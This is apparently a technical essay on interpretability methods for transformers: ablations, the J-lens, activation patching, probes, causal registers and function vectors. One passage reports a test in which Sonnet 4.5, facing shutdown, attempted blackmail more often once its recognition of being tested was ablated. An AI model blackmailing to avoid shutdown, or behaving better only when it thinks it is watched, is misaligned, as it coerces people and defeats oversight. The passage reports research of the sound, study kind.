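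The paper therefore treats an ablation as one point on a scale, where +1 is the normal signal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal reversed. Measuring the response at several points can reveal opposition already present in the intact model. Both processes can occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that as ten attention heads that retrieve information were removed one after another from Pythia-410M, the response of the backup heads grew and the opposition from other heads fell almost to zero. The drop in a model's score after an ablation is therefore a poor measure of how much the removed component normally contributes.

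### What the ablation leaves behind

The J-space ablation is also incomplete. A residual-stream vector in the middle layers typically contains about 25 active J-lens vectors, and the ablation removes at most ten at a time. Some of those ten may be near-duplicates, such as "spider" and "spiders". Concepts without a one-token name may remain largely intact. Nanda also notes that removing a J-lens vector removes only part of the concept, because the vectors are approximate.

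His team encountered this problem or a similar one in Qwen 3.6 27B. On ambiguous sentences, including puns, the J-lens showed Chinese tokens that mean roughly "what does it mean". Removing these tokens' directions had little effect. Subtracting a larger amount, so that the vector pointed away from them, made the model less likely to recognise the wordplay or the rhyme. The first removal may have been incomplete, or the stronger intervention may have damaged the model in other ways. The stronger intervention also amplifies any error in the direction.

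Incomplete removal can make a task look independent of the J-space when it isn't. It can't explain why two-hop accuracy fell to near zero.

### Removing a thought or blocking a word

The failures may also occur simply because removing a word's J-lens vector stops the model from saying that word. Sparing the vectors for the ten most likely next tokens reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, because the vectors overlap. Suppose the direction for "spider" is (1, 0), the direction for "8" is (0.6, 0.8), and h is (3, 4), which is exactly 5 units of "8". Removing the "spider" direction leaves (0, 4), and the amount along "8" falls from 5 to 3.2. The ablation has weakened the answer even though the experimenter spared its vector and h contained no separate "spider" signal.

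The risk is greater in long responses, because each word affects what comes next. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 learns from emails that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. When Gurnee and colleagues removed J-lens vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation", the share of responses in which the model called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13.

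The researchers conclude that recognizing the test had helped keep the model from attempting blackmail. Nanda points out that deleting those words from the output vocabulary might also have greatly reduced how often the model mentioned a test, and that what the model writes about the test affects what it does next. He still expects a real effect, because the unmodified model never attempted blackmail even when it didn't call the scenario a test. That comparison rests on only about 50 runs.

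The problem is easiest to see when the ablation comes after the model's last layer. *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (Singh, 2026) trained a one-layer transformer on strings of brackets. The main experiment mixed six types of bracket, and the model had to predict which brackets could legally come next. A closing bracket is legal only if an earlier bracket of the same type is still open. The number still open is called the stack depth.

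Singh trained a linear probe to read this depth from the final hidden state, extracted the probe's main direction w, and removed a fraction α of the hidden state's component along it. As α increased from 0 to 1, the share of strings the model got entirely right fell to near zero, while removing random directions had no effect. This measure exaggerates small errors, since one wrong prediction makes the whole string count as wrong. A model with 90% accuracy per position would get only about 1.5% of 40-token strings entirely right if its errors were independent. But accuracy per position fell too, so the direction did matter to the output.

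The experiment can't support Singh's conclusion that the depth representation is necessary for the model's internal computation, because the altered vector went only to the decoder, the linear layer that turns the final hidden state into predictions. The decoder's score for a closing bracket is u·h + b, where h is the hidden state, u is a weight vector and b is a bias. If the score depends on depth through the direction w, removing w leaves the score nearly the same whether or not a bracket is open. The model would fail in this way whether w held a count that earlier computation had used or only the final result of whether a bracket may close.

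Later attention heads and MLPs also could not compensate, because none ran after the ablation. Singh acknowledges that the intervention isolates the effect on the decoder's predictions, and proposes as a next step altering the vector in the middle of the network and running the rest of the model.

Gurnee and colleagues ran one middle-layer ablation that is hard to explain as word-blocking. They prompted Sonnet 4.5 with sentences that implied a concept without naming it, such as one about croissants and the Louvre, which implies France. The model then had to name either the country described or a country that the sentence did *not* describe. For 63 items on which the model normally succeeded at both tasks, they removed the J-lens vector for the implied concept from either the earlier or the later part of the J-space band.

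Removing "France" from the later layers made the model less likely to say "France", both in the naming task and in the task where it was supposed to avoid the word. This is expected if removal simply blocks the word. Removing "France" from the earlier layers barely affected the naming task, but made the model about five times as likely to say the word in the avoidance task. An equally large change to another concept of the same kind had a much smaller effect. If the "France" vector only promoted the word, removing it could not have made the model say "France" more often. Something in the later layers must normally use the earlier "France" signal to keep the word out of the answer.

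## Could an intermediate result be readable but unused?

Sonnet 4.5 evidently uses its early "France" signal. There is no such evidence for many other intermediate results that a probe can read, and the model may reach its answer without using them.

Suppose a model answers (4 + 17) * 2, and a probe reads 21 at the position of the closing bracket. In a staged computation, attention carries the 21 to the last position, where later layers double it. Alternatively, attention could carry 4, 17 and 2 to the last position separately, and the layers there could combine them. The 21 at the bracket would then be an unused by-product, even though it is correct and easy to read. Telling the two apart requires finding out what attention carries from the bracket to the last position.

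### Where a head reads and what it copies

An attention head does two largely independent computations, as McCormick (2025) explains. The *query-key circuit* (QK) determines which positions the head reads from:

A(t, s) = softmax over s of [(W_Q h(t)) · (W_K h(s)) / √d]

Here t is the position that receives information, s runs over t and all earlier positions, and d is the length of the vectors that the head compares. The *output-value circuit* (OV) determines what the head copies from them:

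head output at t = Σ_s A(t, s) W_O W_V h(s)

In the leg question, suppose a head at "is" scores "number" at 0 and "webs" at 3. The softmax turns these scores into weights of about 5% and 95%. If the OV circuit copies the identity of animals, the head writes mostly "spider" at "is".

The two circuits can use different parts of the same vector. Changing a part that only W_K responds to changes how much the head reads from "webs", while changing a part that only W_V responds to changes what the head sends to "is". If both matrices ignore some part of the vector, no information from that part reaches "is" through this head. A probe can still use that part, because it can read the whole vector.

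### A quotient that stays where it is

The base-digit networks of Darade and Thorat show how large this difference can be. Given a number N, a base B and a digit position D, a network had to compute

y = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the quotient is 255/16 = 15.94, which rounds down to 15, and 15 mod 16 is 15. The researchers trained three ten-layer transformers from scratch on numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. The networks averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of number and base that were not in their training data.

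In the test prompts, D came after N and B, so attention could bring everything needed for the quotient to D's position. Linear probes at that position suggested that it did, recovering B^D with an R² of 1.00 at layer 0 and the quotient N/B^D with an R² of 0.96 at layer 2. (R² is the share of the variation in a quantity that the probe's predictions account for.) The final answer was most readable at the output positions in the last layer. This looks like a calculation in stages, with the power first, then the quotient, then the answer.

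The researchers then blocked attention from the output positions to D's position. Blocking it in layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75%. Extending the block down to layer 2 reduced accuracy to 91%, and extending it to layer 1 reduced it to 35%. This suggests that the output positions get most of the information they need from D's position very early. That information could still include the quotient, which the probes could already read well in early layers.

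Patching does exclude it for this route. The researchers ran a second prompt, the donor, and recorded the keys and values (W_K h and W_V h) at D's position. They gave these to the output positions at every layer and left the vector at D's position alone, so they changed only what the outputs could read from there. Each donor differed from the original prompt in just one of the three inputs and had a different answer. With made-up donors for the example above, whose original answer is 15, the predictions are:

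| Donor | Answer if the route carries the quotient | Answer if it carries only D | What the networks did in such cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = 100 instead of 255 | 6 | 15 | Kept the original answer in 100% of cases |
| B = 10 instead of 16 | 9 (or 5 if the new base comes along too) | 15 | Kept the original answer in 100% of cases |
| D = 2 instead of 1 | 0 | 0 | Gave the donor's answer in 99.84% of cases |

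The quotient depends on all three inputs, so if the outputs had read the quotient from D's position, donors with a different N or B would have changed the answer. These donors never changed it, although the last row shows that the patch could. The outputs therefore use D's position to determine which digit to report, and they don't use the quotient that the probe finds there.

The quotient could still have reached the outputs from somewhere else. To check, the researchers worked backwards from the outputs and kept only the attention connections whose removal hurt accuracy. About 20% of the candidate connections were enough for 93.40% accuracy. In this reduced network, N, B and D travelled to the output positions mostly separately, and no stable connection brought all three together earlier. This is weaker evidence than the patching, because other connections could account for the missing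 six percentage points and a different subset might work as well.

The training procedure may explain why the networks combine their inputs so late. Darade and Thorat presented N, B and D in all six possible orders. When D comes first, its position can't receive information about N or B, because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The output positions are the only ones that always come after all three inputs, so combining the inputs there works for every order. A network trained on one fixed order might compute the quotient at D's position and use it.

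Darade and Thorat suggest why the quotient is still readable at D's position. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so layers that learned to combine the inputs at the output may produce similar quantities wherever the same inputs are available. They didn't test this, and they leave open how the output positions calculate the answer, which may involve computing a quotient at those positions. The experiments therefore rule out the staged account only for the route from D's position.

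*All for One* (2025) provides related evidence from large language models doing arithmetic without written steps. It restricted the models so that the early layers couldn't do any computation specific to the input, the last token could receive information from other tokens only in a few middle layers, and all remaining computation had to happen at the last token. The models still answered a wide variety of problems with high accuracy, so they can collect the numbers at the last token and do the calculation there.

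Even if the model doesn't use a result that is readable at one token, it may still hold working state at another. In (4 + 17) * 2, a 21 at the closing bracket would probably be a by-product, but later layers at the last token could still compute 21 as a real subtotal and then double it.

### What a probe's score needs for comparison

One way to check whether an R² of 0.96 is strong evidence that training taught the networks to compute the quotient is to predict the quotient from the inputs alone. When Darade and Thorat did this with a linear regression on the raw values of N, B and D, the R² was 0.50 for the quotient and 0.25 for B^D. Both quantities are therefore much easier to read from the networks' vectors than from the raw numbers. This baseline is a little unfair, though, because the networks receive every digit as a separate token with its own vector. A fairer regression would assign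 a separate contribution to each digit.

Another check is to run the same probe on untrained networks. Darade and Thorat measured how much of the remaining room for improvement training had used up:

gain = (R²_trained − R²_untrained) / (1 − R²_untrained)

At D's position, the average gain for the quotient never exceeded 32.8%. At layer 2, where the trained networks reached an R² of 0.96, this implies that the untrained ones already had roughly 1 − 0.04/0.672 = 0.94 or more, so nearly all of the score was there before training. The untrained networks' random weights mix the inputs into hundreds of nonlinear combinations, and a linear probe can apparently estimate the quotient well from these.

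B^D passes this check, with a gain of 98%. Training improved that representation, but changing B in the patching experiment had no effect on the answer. So training can make a quantity easy to read even if the model doesn't use it on the route the researchers tested.

A third check tests whether a probe has memorised its answers. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks*, which give each word a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. For a probe that reads the number of legs from prompts about animals, the control task could assign each animal a random number. If the probe learns these just as well, it may only be identifying the animal and matching it to a memorised number. Testing the probe on animals that weren't in its training data would also help.

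None of these checks can replace patching with donors that differ in one factor at a time. If the donors had differed in N, B and D together, the new D alone would have changed most answers, and it would have been easy to attribute those changes to the quotient by mistake.

### Content that works as an address

Some content affects the answer only by influencing which positions the model attends to. Questions about who did what are useful for finding such content, because the model has to keep several pairs of people and actions separate.

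*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on short stories in which, for example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither sees what the other does. The model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains. The researchers found a mechanism they call a *lookback*. The model labels the drinks by order of appearance. One copy of the label stays next to the drink and serves as an address, and another goes to the position where the model must answer and serves as a pointer. The QK circuit matches the pointer with the address, and the OV circuit brings over the *payload*, the drink itself.

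To test whether the vector holds the answer or a pointer to it, they used a second story in which Carla comes first and her cup contains tea. They patched the vector at the last position of this run into the first run. If the vector holds the answer, the model should now output "tea". If it holds a pointer to the first drink, the model should output "beer", which is the answer in neither run. In Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers, patches between layers 34 and 52 produced "beer", so for almost twenty layers the vector held a pointer to the answer but not the answer itself. Patches after layer 56 produced "tea".

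An earlier lookback uses the character and the object to find the label and copy it to the last position. The second lookback then uses the label as an address for the information it retrieves.

The same paper shows how an experimenter can wrongly conclude that a model doesn't use something. Other stories included a sentence about whether one character could observe the other. Patching that sentence changed the answer only up to layer 23, and patching the question and answer tokens changed it only after layer 31. Between those layers, neither patch worked alone, but patching both together did. The researchers' explanation is that patching only one leaves a pointer that no longer matches its address. So if patching one position doesn't change the answer, that isn't enough to show that the information there is a by-product. The base-digit result doesn't have this problem. If the keys at D's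 position had included an address that depended on N or B, replacing them should have disrupted the match and caused errors, but accuracy stayed at 100%.

Stories with two drinks are easy to handle with "first" and "second". Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to twenty facts on nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. A short example shows their method. The first list is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", and the question is what Tim loves. The second list is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", and the question is what Ann loves. They patched the last-position vector from the second run into the first:

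| What later layers take from the patched vector | Answer |
|---|---|
| The position of the fact, which was second | Jam |
| The name in the question, which was Ann | Ale |
| A pointer to the word "pie", or the word itself | Pie |
| Nothing relevant | Tea |

All three kinds of signal turned up. In lists of twenty, position determined the answer almost alone for facts at the beginning or end, but for only about 20% of answers in the middle. There the signal was blurred, and the model often picked a neighbouring fact. The researchers summed the three signals to predict the model's score for the i-th item:

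score_i = w_P · Normal(i; i_P, σ²) + w_L[i_L] · 1(i = i_L) + w_R[i_R] · 1(i = i_R)

The position, the name and the direct pointer select items i_P, i_L and i_R respectively, and 1(…) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The position signal is a bell curve with width σ, while the others select exactly one item. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the formula's predictions scored about 0.95 for Gemma 2 2B. Using the exact position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating all items as equally likely.

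The "pie" outcome doesn't show whether the vector contained a finished answer or only a pointer to it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the second list so that Ann loves cod, a word that doesn't occur in the first list. The model didn't output "cod" when they patched at the last layer before retrieval, so the vector there held a pointer with no target in the first list. It did output "cod" when they patched one layer later, which shows that it could give an answer from outside that list.

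Both studies used models from 2024 and simple, repetitive texts, although *Mixing Mechanisms* found that the pattern mostly persisted when other sentences separated the facts. Their results also raise the possibility that, before retrieval, a probe could predict "pie" from the last position while the word itself is still elsewhere. A probe can't detect when this happens, and it could happen if the position of the fact, or the name in the question, correlates with the answer in the probe's training data.

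### Routing weights that anyone can read

In a standard transformer, researchers have to infer how later layers use earlier ones. Some newer architectures make part of this visible. With *Block Attention Residuals*, each attention block and MLP receives its own weighted mix of earlier states:

input = Σ_i α_i h_i, with Σ_i α_i = 1

We can print the weights α_i, but a state with a large weight is not necessarily important, and one with a small weight is not necessarily a by-product.

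*When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (Javadov, 2026) tested this on two 0.6-billion-parameter models. One was an ordinary transformer loaded into the new architecture with preset weights. Its printed average weight on the current state was 0.840, exactly what the preset formula gives. The printed numbers were the same for every input of the same form and contained no information about what the model had learned.

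The other model had learned its weights during training. Javadov gave it lists of names and values and asked for the value that went with one name. To measure how much a source mattered, he set its weight to zero, rescaled the others and recorded how far the log-probability of the right answer fell.

| Source | Average weight in the MLPs' mix | Drop in log-probability without it |
|---|---|---|
| Current state | 0.60 | 1.25 |
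| Original token vectors | 0.23 | 6.38 |
| Most recently completed block of layers | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Older blocks | 0.08 | None |

The token vectors had less than half the weight of the current state but five times the effect. A weight gives only the amount of a vector in the mix, not what the vector contains, whether another source contains the same thing, or whether the MLP responds to it. Ordinary attention weights have the same limitation, since they describe the QK circuit but not the OV circuit.

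The exact numbers may not generalise. Javadov tested one model of each type, and the trained one chose the right answer out of four options only 54% of the time. Removing a source may also have no effect because another source can take its place. But the result still shows that average weights can give the wrong ranking.

Looking at individual heads can also mislead. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* examined transformers trained on sequences with several independent hidden factors. The models represented the factors along separate directions, but the work didn't have to be divided among the heads in the same way, because the task constrained only their combined contribution.

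Visible weights still help in deciding where to intervene. In *Multi-Stream Residual Computation in Diffusion Language Models*, Alimaskina, Kazarian and colleagues (2026) gave a diffusion language model two residual streams per position and let it learn which to read from and write to. This kind of model fills in many missing words at once instead of writing from left to right. Through the middle layers, one stream accounted for only 6% of reading and 3% of writing, so its content looked like a by-product.

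The stream turned out to be acting as storage during this quiet stretch. Near the end of the stretch, Alimaskina and colleagues replaced the stream's state with the one it had held after the first MLP. The model's loss rose by at most 0.006, so the early state was still good enough. Shuffling the states between positions did much more damage, so it mattered which state was at which position. The late layers then started to read the stream again. At the positions of visible words, putting copies of the stored state in both streams raised the loss only slightly, while using copies of the other stream's state raised it about fifteen times as much.

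Content that no layer uses for half the network may become important later, and an experiment that covers only the middle layers would miss this. The pattern was weaker in comparable models that predict the next word. The two-stream versions of those models kept reading from both streams throughout.

### The J-lens with attention held fixed

The J-lens finds intermediate results about as well when Gurnee and colleagues compute it with attention patterns held fixed, so it doesn't depend on changes in where heads read. The derivative of a head's output shows what this version leaves out. If the vector at each position s changes by a small δ(s), the output changes by approximately

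Σ_s A(t, s) W_O W_V δ(s) + Σ_s ΔA(t, s) W_O W_V h(s)

The first sum is the change in what the head copies from the positions it already attends to. The second sum comes from the change in the attention weights, ΔA. The fixed version drops this second sum by blocking derivatives through the queries and keys.

The second sum probably matters so little because of averaging. A pointer to the first drink promotes "beer" in one story and "tea" in the next, so it has no consistent effect on any word over a thousand unrelated texts. A representation of "spider", by contrast, makes the word "spider" more likely in many different texts. A middle layer may therefore contain many pointers even when the lens shows nothing of interest.

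The researchers froze attention only while computing the fixed version of the lens. When they removed a direction from the running model, attention could still change, so some of the effect on the output may have come from heads attending to different positions. Removing the fixed version's directions could have a larger effect, but this doesn't show that those directions work only through what heads copy.

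The coordinate swaps on two-hop questions leave the same question open. They show that Sonnet 4.5 uses many of the intermediate results the lens finds, but the swapped concept could act partly by redirecting attention. One could test this by swapping "spider" for "ant" while fixing every later head's attention weights at their values from the original run. If the answer still changes from "8" to "6", the swap doesn't need to redirect attention to work. If the answer stays "8", the later layers were using "spider" at least partly to direct attention.

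## Is the representation a stored value or a switch?

Suppose replacing "spider" with "ant" still changes the answer to "6" when every head's attention weights are held fixed. The animal signal may then supply an *operand*, the value an operation works on. Here, that value would be the animal whose leg count the later layers look up. The signal may instead select which operation runs, as it would if each animal had its own switch.

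### Gates inside the MLP

Llama, Qwen, Gemma and many other model families have a component that suits this kind of selection, the *gated MLP*. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) writes it as

MLP(h) = W_down(σ(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h)

The matrices W_gate and W_up each turn the vector h into a longer list of numbers, one for each neuron in the MLP. The function σ, usually one called Swish, leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry, and W_down turns the result back into a vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream. A single neuron computes

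activation = Swish(w_gate · h) × (w_in · h), with Swish(x) = x / (1 + e^(−x))

and adds its output vector multiplied by this activation.

*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes a neuron that reads and writes the direction for "review" and whose gate responds to the direction for "verb expected". Suppose h contains 3 units of "review" and 4 of "verb expected". The activation is 3 × Swish(4), or about 11.8, so the neuron strengthens "review". If "verb expected" is 0, the activation is 0 however strong "review" is. If "verb expected" is −4 and "review" is still 3, the activation is only about −0.2. "Verb expected" therefore acts as the switch, and "review" supplies the value.

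The formula doesn't fully separate the two roles. Doubling the gate signal from 4 to 8 roughly doubles the output, just as doubling "review" would, so an open gate is also a multiplier. Both matrices also take the same vector as input. Gerstner and Schütze found many neurons whose gate and input weights point in nearly perpendicular directions but seem to represent the same concept, so one concept can both open a gate and supply the value that passes through it. Gates let a model switch computations on and off, but their presence doesn't show which representations do the switching.

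### Overwrite the value, then apply the next step

One successful swap or steering result also doesn't show whether the representation is a stored value or a switch, since the model would output the same "6" in either case. A better test changes the supposed value in a task where the model then has to compute something from it.

Suppose a model tracks a counter on a ring of eight positions, numbered 0 to 7. The counter is at 3 and the next move is +2, so the answer should be 5. Before the model applies the move, an experimenter writes 6 in place of 3. If later layers use the stored position, they compute 6 + 2 = 8, which is position 0 on this ring. If the edit only pushes the model towards the token "6", the model answers 6.

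An answer of 0 could still be a coincidence, because the edit might happen to push towards "0". Keeping the same edit and varying the move excludes that:

| Next move | Answer without the edit | If later layers use a stored 6 | If the edit pushes towards "6" | If the edit pushes towards "0" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 5 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| +1 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| +4 | 7 | 2 | 6 | 0 |

A complex enough switch would still pass the test. The model could have one switch for each position, and the switch for 6 could turn on a table with the right result for every move. But applying this "add 6" operation to a move produces the same behaviour as adding the move to a stored 6. The test does rule out a switch that always has the same effect, such as a pathway that can only output one number.

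### A register that the model updates

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, ran this kind of test on language models with 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to read a list of moves and write the state after each one. A state has two visible bits and one hidden bit. Each move flips one visible bit, so the order of the moves doesn't affect the visible bits, but reversing two moves can give the opposite hidden bit. They used two sets of rules, one based on each of the two non-commutative groups with eight elements, Q8 (the quaternion group) and D8 (the symmetries of a square).

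At the token where the model had written the current hidden bit, they changed the vector at layer 12 of 28:

h_new = h + Π(μ(s̃) − μ(s))

Here μ(s) is the average vector for the current state s, and s̃ is the same state with the opposite hidden bit. Π projects the difference onto a 16-dimensional subspace, which the researchers chose because it separates the two values of the hidden bit. The written token stayed the same, so the text still showed the old state while the vector now contained the new one.

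The model's next hidden bit was correct for the edited state in 80% of cases under the Q8 rules and 91% under D8. Edits in a random subspace, or outside the chosen one, produced that bit only about 2% of the time. In Mistral-7B, the figures for the main edit were 93% and 94%.

To rule out a constant effect of the edit, Shih and colleagues kept the edited state and changed the move. The model gave the next bit that fit the actual move more often than the one that fit the other move, by 57 percentage points in Q8 and 68 in D8. To test whether the edit carried over a ready-made next bit, they took a vector from a real occurrence of the opposite state, in a sequence where the next bit differed from the one the current move required. The model followed the current move in 80% of cases in Q8 and 90% in D8.

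They call the edited content a *causal register* because later computation reads the value and updates it by the task's rule. In Q8, cutting a single attention connection from the edited token to the position where the model predicts the next state removed 94% of the edit's effect. In D8, the effect travelled through more connections, and cutting four of them removed 69%.

This is good evidence against a fixed push towards one token. It can't fully separate a value from a switch, though, because the hidden bit has only two values. The rule for updating it has the form

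b_next = b + e(m, v) mod 2

where b is the hidden bit and e is 0 or 1, depending on the move m and the visible bits v. One can describe b as a number that later layers add. One can equally describe it as a switch that determines whether they output e or its opposite. An eight-valued state like the ring would be a stricter test, since a switch would then have to select among eight rules instead of two.

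Whether a model uses the register also depends on its training. In the original Qwen model, and in one fine-tuned to give only the final state, a probe could read the hidden bit perfectly at the edited token, because the bit was the token itself. But the same edit left both models' next bits at chance. Only the model trained to write every state used the register. The experiment therefore shows that a transformer can learn to compute from an editable value, but not that ordinary models do so when they answer without writing steps.

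When the researchers let the model continue writing after the edit, its final answer agreed with the edited state in 72% of cases in Q8 and 85% in D8. This adds only limited evidence about the representation, because once the model has written a changed next state, it can continue from that text.

### When nobody knows the update rule

Most language tasks have no exact rule like addition on a ring. Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, propose a test that doesn't need one. They save the hidden state after the model has read a text, and only then choose what to ask the model to do, such as look up a relation, reverse it, or combine it with another. Two states count as equivalent if the model's answers have similar probabilities for all these later questions. A state that only promotes one answer shouldn't match a stored value on every question.

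They then compared four ways of compressing these states. One used a single code for all operations, another used a separate code for each, and two others mixed or distributed the information. In Llama-3-8B, describing the model's later responses took 1.187 nats with the single code and 1.481 with the separate codes, at almost the same accuracy. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the figures were 1.292 and 1.508.

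Since the accuracy was so similar, the advantage comes mainly from simplicity, and a simple description of a model's behaviour needn't match its mechanism. There is more direct evidence from blocking the connections that the single code identified, which removed 75% of the effect of transplanting a state, while blocking comparable connections removed 15%. But when Ma and colleagues tried the method on 16 small transformers whose design they knew, it wrongly identified a single shared code in one of the 12 that lacked one. So the results make it more likely that these models have a reusable value, but don't prove it.

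### Function vectors

Some vectors look like switches. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd, Li and colleagues studied prompts that show a task by example, such as a list of words with their opposites followed by a new word. They asked whether the model represents the task "give the opposite" separately from the words.

First they recorded the average output of each attention head at the last token of such prompts. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the examples no longer showed the task, and inserted each head's average output in turn. They selected the heads that raised the probability of the right answer most, across many tasks, and added up those heads' average outputs:

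v_task = Σ ā_head, over the selected heads

They called the sum a *function vector* and added it about a third of the way through the model while it read a new word without any examples. Average accuracy over six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the largest Llama 2. These figures cover only questions that the model could answer when given ten correct examples.

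The same antonym vector has to make the model produce "small" after "big" and "cold" after "hot", so a vector that only pushed towards one particular word would fail. The word comes from the prompt, and the vector determines what the model does with it. This reverses the roles in the ring test, because the experimenter keeps the operation fixed and varies the operand. The vectors also lost much of their effect when the researchers added them in late layers, which suggests that later layers have to do further computation to produce the answer.

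*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extends the construction to arbitrary task prompts, so the vectors needn't come from examples. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a related method, task vectors, which takes the task representation directly from the residual stream rather than from selected heads.

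Shih and colleagues tested whether a function vector recreates the signal that the model uses by itself, which the evidence above doesn't show. They chose two cases where steering worked well: turning present-tense verbs into the past tense in Qwen2.5-7B, and translating English into Spanish in Llama-3.1-8B. They started with prompts whose examples they had shuffled, and measured how much each intervention favoured the right answer over a wrong one. As a reference, they took a prompt with correct examples and copied its last token's vector into the shuffled prompt at a chosen layer and every later one. The table gives each effect as a share of the gain from that reference.

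| Intervention at the chosen layer | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Vector from the correct prompt, at that layer only | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Function vector, scaled to the natural difference between the prompts | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Function vector at full strength | 54% | 82% |
| Another task's function vector, equally large | 67% | −3% |
| Random direction, equally large | 18% | −32% |

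At full strength, the function vectors were 77 times as large as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama. At natural size, they had almost no effect. In Qwen, another task's vector worked slightly better than the past-tense vector, so its success there doesn't depend on a signal specific to that task. In Llama, the effect was specific to the Spanish vector.

Successful steering in these cases didn't restore the model's normal state at the layer where the researchers intervened. But they added the function vectors at layer 7 in Qwen and layer 8 in Llama, and the heads that supply those vectors are in later layers. On a correct prompt, those heads haven't written anything by that point, so it isn't surprising that the natural vector at layer 7 has little effect by itself. A natural task signal may well appear in later layers, and Shih and colleagues acknowledge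 that the test doesn't rule this out.

They also tried adding the vector and subtracting it again later. If the vector had quickly switched the model into a lasting state, the effect should have survived the subtraction. In all fourteen cases, it disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network, around layers 22 to 24 of 28 in Qwen and 18 to 25 of 32 in Llama. The effect may therefore depend on the vector staying present until then. However, if the layers in between had already weakened the vector, subtracting the full amount would leave a push in the opposite direction, which could also cancel the effect.

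Another comparison, on the model trained with the Q8 rules, shows that a correct answer reveals little about the mechanism, because two interventions often led to the same answer through mostly different changes to the residual stream. A function vector built from the model's own written states produced the intended next state in 64% of new examples, not far below the 80% for editing the register. But the function vector's change to the residual stream was about twice as large, and no more than 13% of it (by squared length) lay in the register's subspace.

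### A decision to repeat or switch

In one of the swaps in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the stored content is itself a choice of operation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a prompt with a history of choices between A and B, ending in A, and a statement that the latest outcome had made the model either happy or sad. The model was asked to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch, and then to answer with one letter.

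At the prompt's final full stop, the J-lens showed words like "repeat" and "continuation" in the happy version, and "switch" and "change" in the sad one. Both versions of the prompt mentioned both strategies, so the readout didn't just repeat the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues then replaced each version's strategy directions with the other's. The answer changed from A to B in the happy version and from B to A in the sad one.

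Nanda finds this result particularly compelling because he sees no good reason for a full stop to represent "switch" unless the model selects a strategy there and computes the letter later. An early draft of the answer would be "A" or "B", because the prompt demands a single letter and neither "repeat" nor "switch" is a plausible next word.

The swap seems to select an operation, with the last choice as the operand. There is a gap in the evidence, though. Both versions ended in A, so "switch" always went with B. If the "switch" directions somehow contained a push towards "B", the result would look the same. Histories that end in B would separate the two explanations:

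| Last choice in the history | Strategy after the swap | Answer if the strategy selects an operation | Answer if "switch" pushes towards "B" and "repeat" towards "A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Switch | B | B |
| A | Repeat | A | A |
| B | Switch | A | B |
| B | Repeat | B | A |

The direct push is unlikely because the J-lens averages over unrelated texts, and in most of them the word "switch" has nothing to do with the letter B. Still, the experiment covers only the first two rows.

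If the strategy does select an operation, it is both a value and a switch. Earlier layers compute it from the reported outcome and store it, and later layers use it to decide what to do with the last choice. Write A and "repeat" as 0, and B and "switch" as 1, and the rule becomes

answer = last choice + strategy mod 2

This has the same form as the rule for the hidden bit, and it doesn't determine which term is the operand and which is the operation. Similarly, a computer program can store a reference to a function in a variable and run the function later, a comparison that Todd and colleagues make for function vectors. A representation can therefore be working state because later layers compute with it, and also act as a gate because of how they use it.

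Other experiments would still distinguish the two roles. If the strategy is a value that many computations can use, the same swap should also change how the model answers questions about which strategy it has chosen or whether it will make the same choice as last time. If the strategy is only a switch for this task, the swap should change the letter but may not change those answers.

### Qwen's "what does it mean" tokens

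The four Chinese tokens that Nanda's team found in Qwen 3.6 27B look more like a pure switch. They mean roughly "what meaning", "what does it mean" (in two versions) and "this sentence". Unlike "spider" in the leg question, none of them supplies information about the particular text. They appeared, for example, at the line break after "the drummer boy marched in line". That break is the first sign that the text is a song or a poem, and the J-lens showed "song" or "poem" shortly afterwards. When the team added text that made the genre clear, the tokens became much less prominent and the genre appeared earlier.

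Nanda's best guess is that the model recognises an ambiguous sentence and then runs a procedure to interpret it. On that reading, the tokens mark the switch that starts the procedure, and the sentence is the procedure's input. The order of the readouts fits this reading, at least in the poetry examples. In other ambiguous texts, it was less clear that the right genre followed the tokens. The tokens also appeared after a string of random letters, where they may only indicate that the model can't make sense of the text.

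The causal evidence comes mostly from steering against the tokens. In an example the team selected, Qwen normally explained the pun on "beat" in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", but the steered model praised eggs as a healthy breakfast. Across 50 responses to each of six prompts, steering against these tokens reduced how often the model recognised puns, rhymes and wordplay by more than the comparison steering did. But the team used a steering strength just below the point where responses became incoherent. This matters because, as Shih and colleagues' results show, a vector far above its natural size can change behaviour without reproducing anything the model normally does.

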